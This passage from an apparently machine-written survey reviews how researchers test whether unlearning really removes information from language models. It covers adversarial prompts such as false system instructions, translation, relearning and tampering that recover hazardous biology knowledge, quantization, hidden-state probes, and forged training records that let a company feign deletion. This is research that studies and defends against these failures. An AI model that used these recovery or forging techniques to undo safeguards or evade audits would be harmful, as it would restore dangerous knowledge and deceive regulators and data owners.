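| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0 |

The model before unlearning averaged 87.5 percent, so the best method lowered recovery by only 14.7 points. Claims of authority and false system instructions worked at least 82.5 percent of the time against every method. Multiple choice worked least often, so WMDP, which uses that format, may be one of the least effective ways to bring out what a model knows. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a 30 November post on the same study, summarises the finding as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

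The recovery rates are probably too high in absolute terms. A human annotator checked ten responses and agreed with the automated judge on seven. In two of the three disagreements, the judge counted a false answer the model had invented as a leak. One of these answers gave the wrong professions for an author's parents and still scored 0.739. In the third disagreement, the true answer scored only 0.190 and was not counted as a leak. Ten hand-picked cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

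Some true answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of recovery is the answer that an author called Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never seen the data might well have given the same answer, so a retrained model would be a better comparison than the model before unlearning. But guessing can't explain one response after NPO, which reproduced a full sentence about how an author's style drew on his father's art and his mother's sociology. A few answers like this are enough to show that unlearning failed, whatever the exact recovery rate.

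Peleg and colleagues got a very different result when they used adversarial questions. On models they had unlearned with their own broader training set, role-play, translation and other tricks raised the share of recoverable facts by at most two percentage points. Their measure already counted the worst result across 45 ordinary variants, which left fewer facts for the tricks to expose. They also fixed their questions in advance, whereas Gupta and colleagues revised theirs after each failure. The comparison suggests that a broad set of plain questions can expose much of what an adversarial search would, but neither study tested the other's models.

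### Other languages and scripts

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. They discarded one poor translation and asked all four models the remaining 279 questions. Only 33 of the 1,116 responses, about 3 percent, counted as leaks. The rate was 10 percent in German for every method, 5 percent in Spanish, and zero in Hindi, Arabic and Japanese.

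This does not show that the models had forgotten the facts in those languages. The translated questions used no adversarial framing and were not revised after a failure. A response counted as a leak if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3, a threshold that nobody had checked against human judgement. Most importantly, the study does not report the original model's leak rate in these languages. The researchers had taught that model about the authors in English, so it may never have been able to answer in Japanese. If so, unlearning would be credited with removing an ability the model never had.

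Lizzo and Heck's results were more worrying, because forgetting did not reliably carry over between languages. They used a translated version of TOFU and counted forgetting as successful if the p-value was above 0.1. After they unlearned 10 percent of TOFU's authors from Llama 3 in English, the model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed on the same facts in Hindi's own script. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages. Bilingual reviewers had approved 96.5 percent of a sample of the Hindi translations, so poor translation is unlikely to explain these differences.

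Lizzo and Heck argue from this that success on a fixed set of questions is not enough evidence of privacy. Privacy depends on whether someone can get the information by any route in the relevant threat model, and changing the script is a very small change of route. They consider the reply that a fixed test is a reasonable compromise when wider testing is expensive. They think this justifies a claim about the test, but not a claim that the information is inaccessible. They propose testing in three stages: the original questions, then changes that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases and translations, and finally deliberate attempts to recover the information.

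The argument needs only one failure, but its main example is weaker than it looks. A p-value below 0.1 means that the model's truth ratios differ from the reference's, not that the model answered the questions correctly. The model was also generally less capable in Hindi and Chinese scripts, and damage from unlearning could produce a difference too. Both studies can be right about Hindi, because a model may give no recognisable answers in a language and still differ measurably from a retrained one. Scoring the model's written answers in each language, before and after unlearning, would show whether the facts are accessible in that language.

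### Models that work as agents

An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. K-Bench, published in September 2026, checks an agent's intermediate reasoning, its requests to tools, the tools' results and its final answer for forgotten information. For this test, Yu and colleagues (not the team that studied the order of training) invented 5,000 people with dates of birth, addresses, occupations and employers, and designated 1,000 of them for forgetting.

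In each experiment, the private details were in one place only: the parameters, the prompt or a source that the agent could search. The researchers looked for the details in six places, including a summary that they requested after each task. With the details in the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B and no unlearning, the final answer revealed them in 15 percent of runs. Counting the summary as well raised the figure to 68 percent. The agent often broke down before giving a final answer, which explains part of the gap, but even among runs with an answer to score, only 24 percent of answers leaked the details.

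When the details were in a database, a filter called StaR lowered leakage in the final answer from 83 to 46 percent, but the same details still appeared in the database's replies, so total leakage did not change. This matters if someone can read the agent's logs, but it has little bearing on unlearning, because a database record can simply be deleted. Yu and colleagues criticise TOFU and MUSE for missing leaks from prompts and databases, but neither was designed to detect them.

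Their results for information in the parameters are more relevant. Before unlearning, the older tests could reliably detect whether the parameters held the information. Llama scored 100 percent on a multiple-choice test in the style of WMDP when its parameters held the details and 24 percent when they did not. The truth ratio was 0.06 in the first case and 9.7 in the second. The tests become less reliable after unlearning, which can alter the responses they measure.

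Yu and colleagues then tested twenty published methods that aim to remove information from the parameters. None demonstrably removed it. Most left the details easy to bring out, broke the agent or failed to match a retrained reference, and the best-ranked method differed from one base model to another. Broken agents are a particular hazard for this kind of test, because an agent that cannot finish a task leaks nothing. K-Bench's score therefore multiplies three factors:

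(1 − leakage about forgotten people) × (1 − change in leakage about retained people) × (1 − increase in breakdowns)

A method that stops every leak but changes the second figure by 0.7 and breaks half of the runs scores only 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Input corruption was the only intervention that achieved forgetting and kept the agent usable on all three base models. It detects questions about the forgotten people and replaces their names with noise before the model processes the question. On Llama, it reduced leakage from 68.2 to 0.3 percent and left answers about retained people unchanged. It got one of the best scores on one of the most demanding tests of answers, even though it only suppresses the information and doesn't change the model's parameters.

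### What a set of answers can establish

A model's answers can prove that unlearning failed. If the model gives a detail that it could not have guessed or worked out from the prompt, the information is still in its parameters, however many other prompts it refuses. If the detail could be guessed, the proof also requires a reference model retrained without the data, to show how often such a model would get it right.

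Passing a test shows only that leakage is probably rare for the kind of question asked. If none of n randomly chosen questions reveals the target, the leakage rate for such questions is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. That limit is about 7 percent for 40 questions and 0.3 percent for 1,000. Direct questions about the Challenger disaster could not have given a limit for reverse questions, and an attacker can choose whichever kind works.

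Asking an unlearned model more questions, in more forms, makes it less likely that a failure will go unnoticed. Such testing may provide the most important evidence about a model that people can use only through a monitored service. It provides weaker evidence about a model whose parameters are public, because anyone can remove a filter, train the model further or examine its internal activations.

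## Testing whether the information is still in the weights

Researchers who have a model's parameters can test more directly whether unlearning removed information or only made it harder to reach.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal with a counterfactual. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a developer trained a model on texts with that year and then unlearned it. If unlearning removes the year, nobody should be able to tell from the final parameters which of the two years the texts contained. Formally, the mutual information between the parameters and the answer, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other, is zero. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, the mutual information is one bit when the parameters determine the answer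 and zero when the years remain equally likely given the parameters.

### Training on some facts and testing others

The simplest relearning test trains the model on the forgotten material and counts the steps until the model can answer questions about it again. If it answers correctly after 20 steps, the training may have recovered knowledge still in the weights or taught the material from scratch. To tell which, researchers need to know how many steps the same training takes on a model that never saw the data.

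Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using facts that don't help the model guess one another, such as the year of a treaty and the year of an unrelated earthquake. They apply unlearning to all the facts, train the model briefly on some, and test it on the rest. If accuracy on the remaining facts rises, the answers must already have been in the parameters. Training on some facts can recover the others because unlearning treated both groups alike, so whatever undoes it for one group tends to undo it for the other.

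They built four datasets. One lists major events of the twentieth century with their years. Another takes questions from MMLU and sorts the subjects into categories with little in common, so that training covers some categories and the test another. A third is a version of WMDP in which no two questions draw on the same information. The last pairs random names with random birth years. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, had learned material for the first three in its original training, but the researchers had to teach it the birth years by fine-tuning.

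They unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences and tested them as multiple-choice questions, so a method had to do more than suppress one wording. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, each at a strength that cost at most 5 percent of the accuracy on retained questions. Their measure of the result is

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after the brief training) / (original model's accuracy after the same training)

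On the first three datasets, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gives a score of 25 percent. If the original model scores 70 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent means a score of 61.6 percent, which is 81 percent of the original margin above guessing. By either measure, most of the information was still there. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25 percent, the brief training restored high accuracy on the years.

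To check that the test can detect hidden facts, the researchers built a model that certainly contained them. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the unlearned birthdays and was 82 percent on the birthdays they had not targeted. Retraining the model on some of the unlearned birthdays raised its accuracy on the other unlearned ones to 83 percent.

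A low score on this test is weaker evidence that the facts were removed than a high score is that they remain. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, exposing some would not expose the others. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't measure the removal of an ability such as coding.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

The random birthdays gave a different result from the other facts only after a correction to the dataset. The first version listed some names more than once with different birthdays, and the test recovered the forgotten answers. With the corrected data, recovery stayed high for RMU but was below 35 percent for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. Recovery is a share of the original model's score, which can't exceed 100 percent, so models unlearned with those two methods must also have scored below 35 percent. A model that had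 never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2 percent after the same training, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The two methods therefore seem to have removed nearly all of the information.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, make unlearning look more reliable than it is for facts from the original training. But their evidence comes from a single dataset, and the birthdays also differ from the other facts in being random and unconnected with anything else in the model. Mixing random facts into the original training data could separate the two explanations. The recency effect complicates this further, because Yu and colleagues found that gradient ascent works slowest on the most recently learned material. Slow unlearning may still be thorough, but neither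 study measured both speed and thoroughness.

### Tampering with unlearned models

Later evaluations covered more methods and more kinds of interference. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, unlearned hazardous biology from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with eight methods. They saved each method's model at eight stages and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the activations or parameters directly. To rate the unlearning itself, they used

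unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on hazardous questions and keeps all of its general ability. The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best-scoring version of each of five methods. ELM and representation rerouting are newer methods, and TAR trains the model to resist further training.

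| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

The best prompt attack on representation rerouting gained only two points, but tampering gained 40, so testing with prompts alone would make the method look almost perfect. For every method that left the model useful, Che and colleagues recovered more than 30 points within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. A single step recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted best, but its models often had trouble writing fluently, so its resistance has little practical value.

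Tampering can also help evaluators judge models that people can use only through a service. Fine-tuning on biology texts recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack for 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as a private set of attacks from the UK AI Security Institute for 60. Evaluators can therefore use tampering as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might recover. The estimate will sometimes be far too pessimistic, as it was for representation rerouting. The evidence is also limited because all 65 models descend from the same Llama model.

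Unlearned information can sometimes be recovered with very little training. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model unlearned with RMU. Training on five examples from the retain set raised the model's score on hazardous biology questions from 29.9 percent to 62.4 percent, close to the original model's 64.4. Five examples can't contain the answers to about 1,300 questions, so most of that knowledge must have still been in the model.

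Newer methods have not prevented recovery. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, September 2026) reports relearning tests on the news articles in MUSE. SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, lowered a measure of verbatim recall from 56.3 to zero, but recall rose to 41.3 after 75 steps of training on part of the forget set. For SimNPO, recall rose from 13.9 to 78.9, above the original model's 56.3. Recovery of old knowledge can't easily explain a score higher than the original's, so the training probably taught the model some of the text. This may also account for part of the rise with SAM.

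### Storing parameters at lower precision

Developers often quantize a model, which means rounding its parameters so that it needs less memory. Che and colleagues cite work by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind NPO) which found that unlearning can fail when a model is quantized.

Rounding a model's parameters to fewer bits can restore forgotten content. Suppose a four-bit number's 16 possible values run from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.2. A parameter of 0.52 is rounded to 0.5. If unlearning moves it to 0.56, it is still rounded to 0.5, and the change is lost. If rounding cancels every change, the rounded unlearned model is identical to the rounded original. Eight bits allow 256 values, about 0.012 apart over the same range, so 0.52 and 0.56 stay distinct. The risk is therefore greatest at very low precision and for methods that change each parameter only slightly, which developers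 tend to prefer because they do less damage to other abilities.

One response is to make larger changes to fewer parameters, so that the changes survive the rounding. But larger changes are more likely to harm retained abilities, and a method that survives rounding may still fail other tests. SURE, an unlearning method from the same work by Zhang and colleagues, reduced verbatim recall to zero in the tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, but recall returned to 39.5 after the 75 steps.

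Rounding the weights gives cleaner evidence than further training, because the rounding rule uses no forgotten text and so can't teach the model anything about the forget set. If forgotten answers then return more often than guessing would explain, they were still in the weights.

### Reading the activations

A linear probe makes a prediction from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Researchers train the probe's weights and leave the model unchanged. Li and colleagues took the failure of their probes as evidence that unlearning had done more than hide hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger disagree, because people have extracted answers from models unlearned with RMU on which such probes fail. Activations show only what a model computes from a particular prompt, so they may not reveal everything the parameters hold.

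In image classifiers, unlearning often changes the activations without destroying the differences between them. Suppose the last activations before the output are (1, 5) for a cat photograph that the model will be made to forget, and the model recognises cats by the second number. Unlearning shrinks that number tenfold, giving (1, 0.5), so the model no longer recognises the cat. It also changes the activations for other photographs from (4, 1) to (4, 0.1). Someone who compares those photographs' activations before and after unlearning can see that the second number shrank tenfold, then multiply the cat's second number by ten to recover (1, 5).

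Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *One-Point Contraction*, turned this idea into a test called feature mapping recovery. Using photographs outside the forget set, they fit a linear map from the unlearned model's last activations to the original model's, then applied it to the forgotten photographs. They tested 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The map restored most of the lost accuracy on forgotten photographs. They report the remaining gap to the original model as "a few percent" in one place and 5 to 15 percent in another. The recovered activations also contained enough detail to reconstruct images. Jung and colleagues conclude that existing methods mostly apply a distortion that can be reversed.

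The proposed remedy, one-point contraction, trains the model to give every forgotten photograph activations of zero. If the output layer adds no constants, all ten classes get the same score and a probability of 10 percent each. No map can separate photographs whose activations are identical. In the paper's experiments, this method resisted both feature mapping and relearning, and the model kept its accuracy on retained photographs.

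The test is more useful to a developer than to an attacker, because fitting the map requires the original model's activations. Its result should also be compared with the result for a retrained model. If the forget set is a random selection, a retrained model classifies most of it correctly anyway, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the unlearned model still holds anything specific to those photographs. Jung and colleagues deliberately put forgetting ahead of matching a retrained model. A retrained model would rarely give all ten classes the same probability for an ordinary photograph of a cat, so uniform probabilities could reveal which photographs were in the forget set.

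### Unlearned and residual information

An audit published in January 2026 tries to measure how much unlearning has removed. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, train probes to predict whether a text belongs to the forget set. Let Y be the correct label, B the original model's activations and U the unlearned model's. They divide the information that each set of activations carries about the label:

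I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

I(Y; U) = information found only in U + residual knowledge

Residual knowledge is information that the activations of both the original and the unlearned model contain, while unlearned knowledge is found only in the original's. To estimate residual knowledge, Goel and colleagues train a linear probe on each model to predict which of two labels a text has, and push the two probes to agree on every text. If the labels are equally common, the label carries one bit of information, so residual knowledge ranges from zero, when the agreeing probes can do no better than guess, to one bit, when they are always right and confident.

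The table shows their results, in bits, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The audit's main strength is its comparison with a retrained model, for which residual knowledge was 0.002 bits. The retrained model receives the same texts, so it should also have scored higher if the label could be predicted from names or wording alone.

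The exact figures are less convincing. By definition, the two parts add up to I(Y; B), which depends only on the original model, so the sum should be the same for every method, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89. The ranking may still be informative, because models with more residual knowledge were easier to attack. The correlations were between 0.45 and 0.71 across three model families and two kinds of attack, compared with only 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard membership test.

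Goel and colleagues also use the probes to decide when an unlearned model should decline to answer. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two probes give to membership in the forget set, then

risk = ½(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

For one forgotten author, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.85, giving a risk of 0.82. For another, they were 0.95 and 0.17, and the risk was only 0.12 because the second probe no longer detected the author. Declining the high-risk questions raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. This counts as suppression because the model's parameters don't change.

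The audit measures whether a probe can tell that a question concerns a forgotten author, not whether the model retains facts about that author. The probe could succeed using only unusual activations for the author's name, even if the model retains no information about where the author was born.

### Recovering answers from hidden states

In a September 2026 study, Reisizadeh and colleagues try to recover the answers themselves. A language model's final step turns its last activations, or hidden states, into a score for each possible next word, then turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the only possible words are "1948", with a score of 2, and "1949", with a score of 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 percent, and adding 3 to both scores changes neither. Suppose one activation is 0 when the correct answer is 1948 and 3 when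 it is 1949, and the final step adds it equally to every score. Anyone who reads that activation can tell which answer is correct, even though the activation doesn't affect the output.

Their theorem generalises the example. Consider one direction in the hidden states. Let μ be the average position along it for each possible meaning, and τ² the variance of the random noise around that average. Let ε measure how unevenly a move in this direction changes the scores. Under their assumptions,

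information about the meaning in the hidden states ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

information about the meaning in the output ≤ ε² Var(μ)

N(μ) measures how widely μ is spread. A developer can make ε zero by changing only the final step, which removes this information from the output but leaves the hidden states unchanged. The first bound requires a continuous range of meanings. For a finite list of answers, N(μ) is zero and the bound is trivial, but the example with two years shows that the hidden states can still keep information that is missing from the output. The theorem proves that unlearning can fail in this way but doesn't establish how often it does.

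To test whether unlearned models still hold the information, Reisizadeh and colleagues gave each layer its own copy of the model's final step, trained the copies on 80 percent of the forget set and tested them on the rest. Each copy serves as a probe that writes an answer, unlike a linear probe that chooses between labels. For one question about a news article, models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO gave the years 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes on a late layer of each model gave the correct year, 2005. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the researchers found that hidden states leaked substantial information even when the output seemed safe.

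RMU did poorly on hazardous biology in this test, although it had the least residual knowledge in the January audit. The audit used linear probes on the final layer to detect membership in TOFU, while the September study looked for written answers to WMDP questions at every layer. Both results can be right, because a method can remove a simple sign of membership and still leave the content recoverable.

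The September result is harder to interpret because Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report the same probes on a retrained model. The probes learn from forget-set answers, so they may pick up patterns that help with the remaining questions. On TOFU, for example, a random split would put questions about the same author in both the probes' training and test sets. A specific year is harder to guess from such patterns, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often the probes recover details like that.

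Their proposed remedy, PARS, trains probes to recover the forgotten text while training the model to defeat them. It minimises

forget loss + α × (retain loss) − β × (average loss of the best probes)

where α and β set the weights of the last two terms. On the MUSE articles, verbatim recall after relearning was 26.8, compared with 41.3 for SAM. This is a reduction of 35 percent, although the researchers claim 61 percent in their introduction. On TOFU, PARS and NPO had the same score after relearning.

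PARS also lowered a membership score from −1.8 in the original model to −104.6, while no other method went below −6.3. The researchers treat lower scores as better because a low score means the model finds the text improbable. But a model retrained without the text would probably not score that low, and such an extreme score could help someone identify the forgotten examples.

### When a test supplies the information

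Feng and colleagues argue that many of these tests can't establish that unlearning failed. They used Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, so its original training data contained nothing about TOFU's invented authors. Training it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about those authors significantly raised its accuracy on other questions in the set. A tester would have counted the same rise in an unlearned model as recovered knowledge.

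They attribute the rise to spurious correlations, patterns in the data that help with unseen questions. Because there were ten questions per author, training on one may also have helped with others about the same author. Both explanations undermine relearning tests on TOFU that have no control.

Prompts can add information too. Łucki and colleagues used a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55 percent. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the string can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. The answer to a four-choice question takes 2 bits, so specifying the answers to 55 percent of the 1,300 questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. In principle, the string could therefore contain all the answers the model got right.

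This calculation shows that the string has enough room for the answers, but not that it contains them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct source for most of the answers. Some information could have come from the original model, because the search favoured strings that made the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's. Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the WMDP questions until it overfitted, then searched for a string that worked on it. The same string raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They see this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. The string could also have helped the model use information it already had. In either case, accuracy rose by about 14 points in a model that had not undergone unlearning.

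Their other objection is that results depend on the task. Models tended to relearn from fewer examples when those examples had the same format as the unlearning data. After relearning, models regained their original accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but showed no similar recovery when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, particularly for NPO. With an optimised string, accuracy was 53.9 percent by letter but only 26.3 percent when the model had to write the answer.

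The format can also mislead in the other direction. Shone and Dunlap studied 23 published models and found that many chose letters at close to chance but still ranked the correct answer text first. In another test, Feng and colleagues searched for short prompts that would make models give correct answers, and the ranking of methods depended on the task. RMU and NPO both made correct answers slightly harder to elicit than from the original model when the models chose among four letters, but NPO tended to make them easier to elicit when the models had to write the answer.

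Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible (minimal information injection) and cover the ways people will use the model (downstream task awareness). They recommend that researchers report how much information a test could have added and show results in several formats.

### Comparing with a model that never had the data

The table applies the two principles to four of the studies. The third column shows whether the researchers ran the test on a model without the forgotten data, which reveals how much the test adds.

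| Study | Possible source of added information | Control without the data | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Little, as the facts are independent | Yes, for birthdays | Multiple-choice answers |
| Che and colleagues | Biology texts and sample questions | No | Multiple-choice answers |
| Goel and colleagues | Labels used to train the probes | Yes | Membership in the forget set |
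| Reisizadeh and colleagues | Forget-set answers | None reported for the probes | Written answers and verbatim recall |

Deeb and Roger come closest to meeting the first principle. They rely on multiple-choice questions, which falls short of the second, but this matters less for their conclusion. A model can't do much better than chance on independent facts unless it has information about them, so success in one format shows that the information is present. Asking the model to explain the facts in writing would test how usable the information is.

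The tampering results of Che and colleagues are also hard to explain as new learning, because a single training step on 64 examples is unlikely to teach a model the answers to hundreds of other biology questions. A model that had never seen hazardous biology would still be a useful control. It might learn quickly from the same texts because it knows ordinary biology, so only recovery beyond what it learned would suggest that the unlearned model still held the information.

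Probe results also need to be compared with those from a model retrained without the data. A probe has its own parameters, so it can learn to guess answers from its training examples or from clues in the question. If a probe recovers 30 percent of the answers from an unlearned model and 28 percent from a retrained one, only the difference of two points could be a trace of the forgotten data. Even a real trace may not affect the model's behaviour, because later layers may not use it. But if the parameters are public, anyone can still attach a probe and read the answers.

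When researchers add facts by fine-tuning, they can use the model from before the fine-tuning as a control, because it never had those facts. But tests on such facts may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. For facts from the original training, a control requires training another large model without them, which unlearning is meant to avoid, though some experiments train such a control at a small scale. The independent facts used by Deeb and Roger are a substitute that takes less computation, but they don't exist for every kind of knowledge that a developer might want to remove.

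## Proving to an outsider that data were removed

The tests described so far suit a developer who wants to know whether unlearning worked. Regulators and people who have asked a company to delete their data need proof. They usually can't retrain the model for comparison, and they have to consider that the company might prefer to keep benefiting from the data and avoid paying for retraining. *Unlearning Imperative* (Kang, Bui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes evaluation, which measures how well an unlearning method performs, from verification, which certifies that unlearning happened and gives a bounded guarantee, such as a limit on the probability that the certificate is wrong. The paper reviews research up to July 2025 and concludes that language models have no widely accepted standard for either.

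### Two datasets, one model

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that showing that a model's parameters match those of a model retrained without the data does not prove that the data were removed, because different datasets can produce the same parameters.

The one-parameter regression y = wx shows how, with new data. The gradient of half the squared error on one example is x(wx − y). A company trains on four points in two batches, {(1, 2), (2, 3)} and {(1, 0), (2, 4)}. The average gradients are

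½[(w − 2) + 2(2w − 3)] = (5w − 8)/2

½[(w − 0) + 2(2w − 4)] = (5w − 8)/2

The batches have no point in common, but their gradients are equal at every value of w. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, training on either batch moves w to 0.4, then to 0.7, and eventually to 1.6. Someone who sees only the final slope can't tell which batch the company used, or whether it used both.

The owner of (2, 3) asks the company to delete it. The company leaves the model unchanged and claims to have trained only on the second batch. Training on that batch does give 1.6, so comparing the parameters supports the claim. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning should not be defined as closeness to a retrained model, since training with or without the data can produce the same parameters.

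The example does not fully support that conclusion. Retraining on all three remaining points gives w = 10/6, or about 1.67. To justify 1.6, the company also had to leave out (1, 2), which nobody had asked it to delete. Anyone who knows the other three points and that the missing input was 2 can also recover the deleted point by solving (10 + 2y)/10 = 1.6, which gives y = 3. The fact that some other dataset could have produced the same parameters is not enough for an unchanged model to satisfy the (ε, δ) definition, because the probabilities in that definition depend on the whole procedure, including how it picks its batches.

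Thudi and colleagues reply that a company that controls the sampling can change how often it draws each batch until the probabilities match as well. The definition therefore needs a sampling rule that the company can't adjust after a deletion request, and an outsider needs evidence that the company followed the rule.

### Forging the training record

The company could provide a record of its training, using a scheme called proof of learning. It saves the parameters at regular intervals, along with the batches and settings it used. An auditor loads one saved state, repeats the training that led to the next one and compares the results. The auditor has to tolerate small differences, because processors may add numbers in different orders and round them differently.

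Jia and colleagues designed proof of learning to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who has only the final parameters would have to invent a whole plausible training history, but a company that wants to avoid unlearning already has a real one and needs to change only the steps that used the deleted example. In the regression, the company replaces the first batch with the second wherever the first occurs, and every step still gives exactly the recorded result. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

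Two batches rarely have identical gradients in a neural network, but averaging brings large batches close together. Let σ² be the total variance of the updates that single examples produce. For a random batch of b examples,

Pr[the batch's update differs from the mean update by at least ε] ≤ σ²/(bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10 percent for batches of 1,000 and 1 percent for batches of 10,000. Two batches that are each within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, the probability that one dataset can forge another approaches 1 as the batches grow.

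They also tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches of 1,000 images without the deleted one and kept the batch whose update came closest to the original. The resulting parameters were a distance of about 10⁻⁶ from the recorded ones. When they drew from only 1,000 images in total, the error was still below 10⁻⁴.

They argue that forbidding changes to the record wouldn't help, because the company can write a new record that forges the old one. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure that someone carried out, and that a company can support its claim to have unlearned data only by using a procedure designed for outside scrutiny.

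### How hard forging is in practice

Later researchers dispute how much of a threat this is. Baluta and colleagues (2023) point out that training is deterministic if the auditor has the original random seeds, software and hardware. The auditor can then require zero error, which Baluta and colleagues prove existing forgeries can't achieve. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider this requirement too strict when the original hardware isn't available. They measured the error from honestly repeating the training and compared it with the error from forging.

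The experiments used four networks with between 1,600 and 5.7 million parameters, trained on tables, images and film reviews, and repeated each training step ten times. In 32-bit arithmetic on the same hardware, the honest error was at most about 10⁻⁶. Forgeries that replaced a whole batch had errors at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest error. In bfloat16, a less precise number format that speeds up training, the honest error reached 6 × 10⁻⁴, and the errors of whole-batch forgeries were still about 100 times larger.

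Replacing a single example in a batch of 100 is easier. In bfloat16, the forgery error was one to ten times the honest error. Examples the model already fits well are the easiest to replace, because their gradients are close to zero, so another well-fitted example has almost the same effect. Early in training, the model fits few examples well, so the forgeries are worse. The company has to forge these early steps too, because a deleted example normally recurs in every pass through the data.

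The forgery by Thudi and colleagues had an error of 10⁻⁶. On a similar network for digits, Suliman and colleagues found that honest training produced errors of about 10⁻⁸ when repeated on the same graphics processor, but between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ when repeated on a different model of processor. An auditor with a threshold of 10⁻⁸ would catch the forgery but would also reject an honest company that trained on different hardware from the auditor's. A threshold loose enough to accept that company might let the forgery through.

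The auditor also has to check the right steps. If each pass through the data has 600 batches and one of them contained the deleted example, an auditor who checks 100 randomly chosen steps has only about a 15 percent chance of including a forged one. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that repeating every training step may be impossible with large language models.

A forgery with no error would defeat any threshold. Suliman and colleagues prove that in fully connected classifiers, two different examples never have the same gradient. Infinitely many larger batches can have the same average gradient, and the researchers constructed some, but these contained pixel values that no real image file can have, so an auditor could reject them. There is no known efficient way to find valid batches, and the researchers conjecture that finding them may be computationally infeasible. Exact forging looks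 easy in the regression because the model has only one parameter and accepts any numbers as data.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimate how rare suitable replacements are. For an example with d input features, they prove under mild conditions that the volume of inputs whose gradients come within ε of a target shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r counts the directions in which changing the input hardly changes the gradient. If d − r is 10, making the tolerance ten times stricter lowers this bound by a factor of 100,000. A forger would therefore need highly unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. This doesn't contradict the theorem about large batches. Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink towards zero, while Thudi and colleagues hold it fixed and let the batches grow.

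The probability results assume that the data are spread out, but real datasets often contain duplicate photographs and articles. An exact copy has the same gradient as the original, so a company that has one can forge the record without unusual data.

### Retraining on chosen batches

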